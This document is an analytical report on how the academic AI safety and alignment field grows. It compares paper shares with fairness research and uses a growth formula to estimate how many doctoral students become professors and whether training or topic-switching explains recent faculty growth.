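Comparing the areas in the same calendar year puts safety at a slight disadvantage if it started later. Fairness in machine learning had its first dedicated workshop, FAT/ML, in 2014. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 paper that set out a technical research agenda, is often used as the starting point for safety.

| Share of papers at the ten conferences | Fairness (from 2014) | Safety (from 2016) |
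|---|---|---|
| After six years | About 1.8% (2020) | Below 1.5% (2022) |
| After nine years | About 2.0–2.8% (2023) | 6.4% (2025) |

The fairness shares assume that fairness was 40% of ethics papers. The upper limit for safety in 2022 is based on the 126 safety papers that Silva and Oduro found in 2021 and 2022 combined, so the real share was probably closer to 1%.

Counting from these dates, safety was behind fairness after six years and well ahead after nine, but the result depends heavily on the starting point. Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, which brought many people to the subject, came out in 2014. Counting from then, safety's ninth year is 2023, when it had 1.5% of papers and was still behind fairness.

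The timing of chatbots' public release probably affected growth more than the age of either field did. The number of safety papers more than tripled between 2023 and 2024, soon after the release of ChatGPT. By then, fairness researchers already had a large body of work on credit, hiring and policing, much of which didn't depend on language models.

Robustness can't go in the same table, because Carlini's list covers preprints from anywhere, while the fairness and safety figures cover accepted papers at ten conferences. The field's starting date is also debatable, because Rando and colleagues cite a 2004 attack on spam filters, but research on adversarial examples in deep learning began in 2013. Counting from 2013, the area had more than 1,000 preprints after six years. A valid comparison would need similar lists of preprints for fairness and safety, and all the lists would have to treat jailbreak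 papers the same way.

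## How many professors today's doctoral students can become

If today's 150 to 400 safety students have the same careers as other computer scientists, about 15 to 40 of them will eventually become professors at universities that award doctorates. That is roughly three to seven new professors a year, which is probably about as many as the field loses. Most of the recent growth in alignment professors must therefore have come from people who were not students in alignment groups.

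### A model of growth

A simple formula gives the yearly growth rate, g, of the number of professors in a field:

g = s × p / T + c − e

- s is the number of doctoral students per professor
- p is the share of graduates who become professors in the field
- T is the number of years a doctorate takes
- c is the number of professors who switch into the field each year, as a share of those already in it
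- e is the share who leave each year, because they retire, take another kind of job or change subject

Dividing the number of students per professor (s) by the years each student takes to graduate (T) gives the number of graduates per professor per year. A professor with four students who each take 5.5 years produces 0.73 graduates a year, or one about every 16 months. At that rate, if 10% of graduates become professors, training adds 7.3% a year to the number of professors. If 3% of professors leave each year and nobody joins from elsewhere, the number grows by 4.3% a year.

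Faster growth requires a much higher p. For the field to grow by 15% a year without switchers, training would have to add 18% a year, so p, the share of graduates who become professors, would have to be 18% × 5.5 / 4, or about 25%.

The term for switching, c, differs from the others because switchers come from outside the field, so their number doesn't depend on how many professors are already in it. Twenty switchers a year would add 11% to a field of 190 professors but 5% to a field of 400.

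#### Why a growing field gets less from training

The formula assumes a steady state, in which the field stays the same size. In a growing field, someone who becomes a professor this year may have started a doctorate seven or eight years ago, when there were fewer professors to admit students.

Suppose each professor admits the same number of students every year, and d is the number of years between the doctorate and the professorship. The formula becomes:

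g = (s × p / T) × (1 + g)^−(T + d) + c − e

With a two-year postdoc, T + d is 7.5 years in the example. Leaving out switching and losses, this delay lowers growth from 7.3% to 5.0%. The effect is far larger in a field growing by 28% a year. The field would have been less than a sixth of its present size 7.5 years ago, so training would add only about 1.1% a year to the number of professors. The other 27 percentage points of growth would have to come from elsewhere.

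### Measured values

#### Time to a doctorate

The National Science Foundation's National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics surveys everyone who earns a research doctorate in the United States. Its table *Computer and information science research doctorate recipients, statistical profile by sex* puts the median time to a computer science doctorate in 2024 at 5.7 years from the start of the doctoral programme, or 6.8 years from the start of any graduate study. The median age at graduation was 30.4.

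A median for graduates leaves out students who drop out. Another way to estimate T is to divide the number of students by the number who graduate each year. In the 63 departments with complete records, the Computing Research Association counted 10,056 computer science doctoral students and 1,351 doctorates in 2025, which gives 7.4 years. This is higher than the median partly because some students never finish, and partly because growing enrolment means a large share of students are in their early years.

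British doctorates are usually shorter. The safe AI centre at King's and Imperial offers four-year doctorates, and setting T to four years in the worked example raises the result from 7.3% to 10% a year.

#### Students per professor

The field as a whole has about 0.8 to 2.1 students per professor, based on 150 to 400 students and the middle estimate of 190 professors. Four per professor is therefore too high for the field, though it fits the best-known safety groups, which probably have three to five students each.

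Even across computing in general, the example is generous. It implies 0.73 graduates per professor per year, while the median programme awards 0.45.

Lack of interest is probably not what keeps s low. In the departments that the Computing Research Association follows over time, doctoral applications rose by 78% between 2022 and 2025 (own calculation), yet new computer science admissions were lower in 2025 than in 2021. The National Academies report that computing programmes would admit more students if they had the money and professors to train them. A new fellowship can therefore raise the number of alignment students quickly, but only where a suitable supervisor has room for another student.

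#### The share who become professors

In 2024, 9.3% of computer science doctoral graduates were going straight into tenure-track posts. That is the product of three percentages in the National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics' *Computer and information sciences research doctorate recipients, postgraduation plans by sex*. It reports that 54.9% of graduates had a definite job other than a postdoc, 28.0% of those were going to universities or colleges, and 60.7% of that group had tenure-track posts.

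Another 21.6% were starting postdocs. *Competition for engineering tenure-track faculty positions in the United States* (Roy, Velasco and Edwards, 2024) cites earlier research showing that about a third of postdocs in the physical sciences and engineering find a tenure-track post within five or six years of their doctorate. If the same share of computer science postdocs do, they add 7.1 percentage points, which brings p to about 16%.

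However, many of these posts are at colleges without doctoral programmes. In Wills's count of adverts for 2024, 61% of tenure-track posts were at institutions that award computing doctorates. Counting only that share of posts lowers p to about 10%, the value used in the worked example.

The hiring records of doctorate-granting departments give a slightly lower figure. These departments filled 303 assistant professorships in 2025. Among new professors whose previous position the Computing Research Association knew, 55% were recent postdocs or had just finished a doctorate, which suggests about 165 first appointments. The association's survey also recorded about 2,200 new doctorates, so p would be 7.5%. This estimate is approximate because some of those hired had trained abroad and some graduates took posts in other countries.

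Roy and colleagues use a different method and get 12% to 13% for computer science between 2018 and 2021. They divide each year's graduates by the number of tenure-track professors and multiply by 20, the average length of a professor's career in years. By this calculation, a typical professor trains about eight people over a career. If the number of posts stays the same, only one of the eight can take over when the professor leaves.

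That estimate assumes no growth, so it can't be used to predict growth. If you put it into the formula with the same number of graduates per professor, training always adds 5% a year, exactly enough to replace the one professor in 20 who leaves each year.

The limit also applies more to computing as a whole than to alignment. When a database professor retires, a department can hire an alignment graduate as the replacement. Alignment could have a p of 25% for years while other subjects had less than 12%, as long as departments kept giving it a larger share of their posts.

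Alignment students may be more or less likely than the average doctoral student to become professors. Roy and colleagues cite research finding that about 80% of tenure-track professors hired between 2011 and 2020 had trained at 20% of American universities. Many alignment students are at places like Berkeley and Carnegie Mellon, which should help them. But companies may attract a larger share of them than of other graduates, and some hiring committees may doubt their work.

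The weaker job market will also lower p for people graduating now. Departments advertised a third fewer tenure-track posts for 2026 than for 2024. If the share of graduates going straight to such posts fell in proportion, it would drop from 9.3% to about 6%. New computer science doctorates also rose by 16% in 2025, so more people are competing for these posts.

#### The rate of leaving

Computing departments reported 267 departures in 2025, of which 130 were people who had retired, died or taken a non-academic job. That equals about 3% of the number of tenure-track professors in North American departments (4,220), though some of the 130 were probably not on the tenure track. The 130 excludes professors who moved to another university, because they can continue the same research there.

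Alignment professors are probably younger than the average professor, so fewer of them should retire. But they can stop working on alignment while keeping their jobs, and no survey of departures counts professors who return to an earlier subject.

### Low and high values

The table shows the formula's results for several combinations of these values, all assuming no topic switching. The low case uses the 20-year career from Roy and colleagues' method for e. The high case treats the whole field as if it consisted of large, well-known groups with very few departures.

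| Case (arithmetic) | s | T | p | Added by training | e | Growth without switching |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.8 | 7.4 | 7.5% | 0.8% | 5% | −4.2% |
| Middle | 1.5 | 5.7 | 10% | 2.6% | 3% | −0.4% |
| Worked example | 4 | 5.5 | 10% | 7.3% | 3% | 4.3% |
| High | 5 | 5.7 | 16% | 14.0% | 1% | 13.0% |

The middle case is the most plausible for the field as a whole. With 190 professors, about five newly trained researchers would become professors each year, and nearly six professors would leave. This fits the earlier estimate, based on job adverts, of two to seven new safety professors a year. The two estimates share some assumptions about computing departments, but this one starts from students rather than vacancies.

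A few successful groups could reach the high case, but it is hard to believe that all groups would, because the 16% includes posts at colleges where a professor would have no doctoral students. A field that sent many graduates to such colleges would gain professors but soon have fewer doctoral students per professor.

### What explains the faculty list's growth

The Future of Life Institute's faculty list has grown 28% a year, well above even the high case. At 7.3% a year, the list would have grown from 34 names in April 2024 to about 41 in November 2026, but it reached 64. Training on the scale of the worked example would account for about seven of the 30 added names, and the lag between admission and professorship would lower that number.

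Up to 17 of the newcomers look like recent first appointments, though. They may not have been students of alignment professors, since someone can write a thesis on computer vision, move into alignment as a postdoc and then become a professor. The formula has no separate term for such people, so c includes them along with existing professors who switch to alignment.

Late sign-ups could explain much of the rest of the list's growth. If there are about 190 alignment and safety professors, two thirds of them have yet to join. Adding them could keep the list growing by 28% a year for more than four years, even if no new professors entered the field. This source of growth must eventually run out, so a slowdown in the list would be hard to interpret.

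Topic switching has no such limit in the near future. For a field of 190 to grow by 28% a year with training and losses as in the middle case, about 54 people a year would have to join from outside. That equals 1.3% of the tenure-track professors in North American computing departments. A small change in what established professors study can therefore add more people to the field than alignment groups add by training successors.

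### One class of students

A student who started an American doctorate in autumn 2023 will finish in spring 2029 at the median pace, though a fast one could finish in 2028.

| Stage | Straight to a professorship | After a two-year postdoc |
|---|---|---|
| Finishes the doctorate | Spring 2029 | Spring 2029 |
| Starts as assistant professor | Autumn 2029 | Autumn 2031 |
| Applies for tenure, in the sixth year | 2034–35 | 2036–37 |
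| First student of their own graduates | Mid-2035 | Mid-2037 |

These dates assume that the new professor recruits a student immediately. Many will need a year to win a grant or take part in their first admissions round. Someone who spends five years as a postdoc wouldn't see a student graduate until about 2040.

The longer route is the usual one into departments with doctoral programmes. Of 100 people who finish alongside this student, about 16 might become professors, perhaps ten of them somewhere with doctoral students.

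The Computing Research Association expects the recent fall in admissions to reduce the number of doctorates in the early 2030s, and later the number of candidates for academic jobs. The number of safety students could still rise if more of those admitted choose the subject. Students who graduate in those years may face less competition for professorships, unless departments have cut posts by as much as they cut admissions.

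### Whether the delay defeats the purpose

A student who starts in autumn 2026 would finish in 2032 at the median pace. Forecasts of when AI will be able to do most research itself range from a few years away to the middle of the century or later. The examples used here are 2029 for a short forecast and 2045 for a long one.

If the short forecast is right, nobody who starts a doctorate now will become a professor in time to matter. The student would have less than three years and would probably spend part of that time on courses. A talented programmer could instead do ten weeks of research at MATS, then join a company's safety team or a government institute within a year. On this view, a doctorate takes up the years in which the person could have contributed most.

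This objection is strongest for people who can already do useful research and have an offer to do it elsewhere. Someone who needs several years of training would not contribute much by 2029 on either path.

A doctorate also has value before it ends, because students publish while they study. Many of the safety papers at the big conferences are probably their work, and a student who starts in 2026 could have a first paper out by 2028. Starting a doctorate doesn't commit that student to waiting until 2032 either. Students can leave if the situation becomes urgent, as Collin Burns did when he went from Berkeley to OpenAI, although leaving early makes it much harder to become a professor later.

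The long forecast strengthens the case for a doctorate, though perhaps not by giving the student time to train many successors. If the student becomes a professor in 2032 or 2034 and recruits students at the rate of the median programme, only about two or three of those students would have graduated by 2045, because two generations of doctorates take so long.

By autumn 2045, the professor's students would have done about 21 to 26 student-years of research (own arithmetic). But only about one graduate in ten reaches such a post, so the average is two or three student-years per graduate, less than the 5.7 years each spent on their own doctorate. For a typical student, the research they do during the degree is a better reason to start one than the hope of training others.

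Paying for more doctoral students may not produce more alignment professors, because the students who most wanted to be professors would still be competing for the same few posts. The National Academies, writing about computing in general, warn that universities can overreact to demand in fast-growing areas like AI, leading to too many graduates, longer postdocs and lower salaries. In alignment, jobs outside universities could absorb many of the extra graduates.

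Professors who switch to alignment can put students to work on it within months, while a new doctoral student would need six to eight years to become a professor. This is the best answer to the worry that advanced AI may arrive before today's doctoral students become professors, and it suggests that funding an established professor's first alignment project may be more urgent than funding a new doctorate.

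Switching to alignment also takes time, because the professor has to learn the subject and a student halfway through a thesis on image recognition may not want to start again. The professor may choose a topic close to the old one, such as jailbreaks, so quick switching would help some parts of alignment much more than others. A new student with no earlier thesis to finish may be best placed to take the lab into a less familiar topic.
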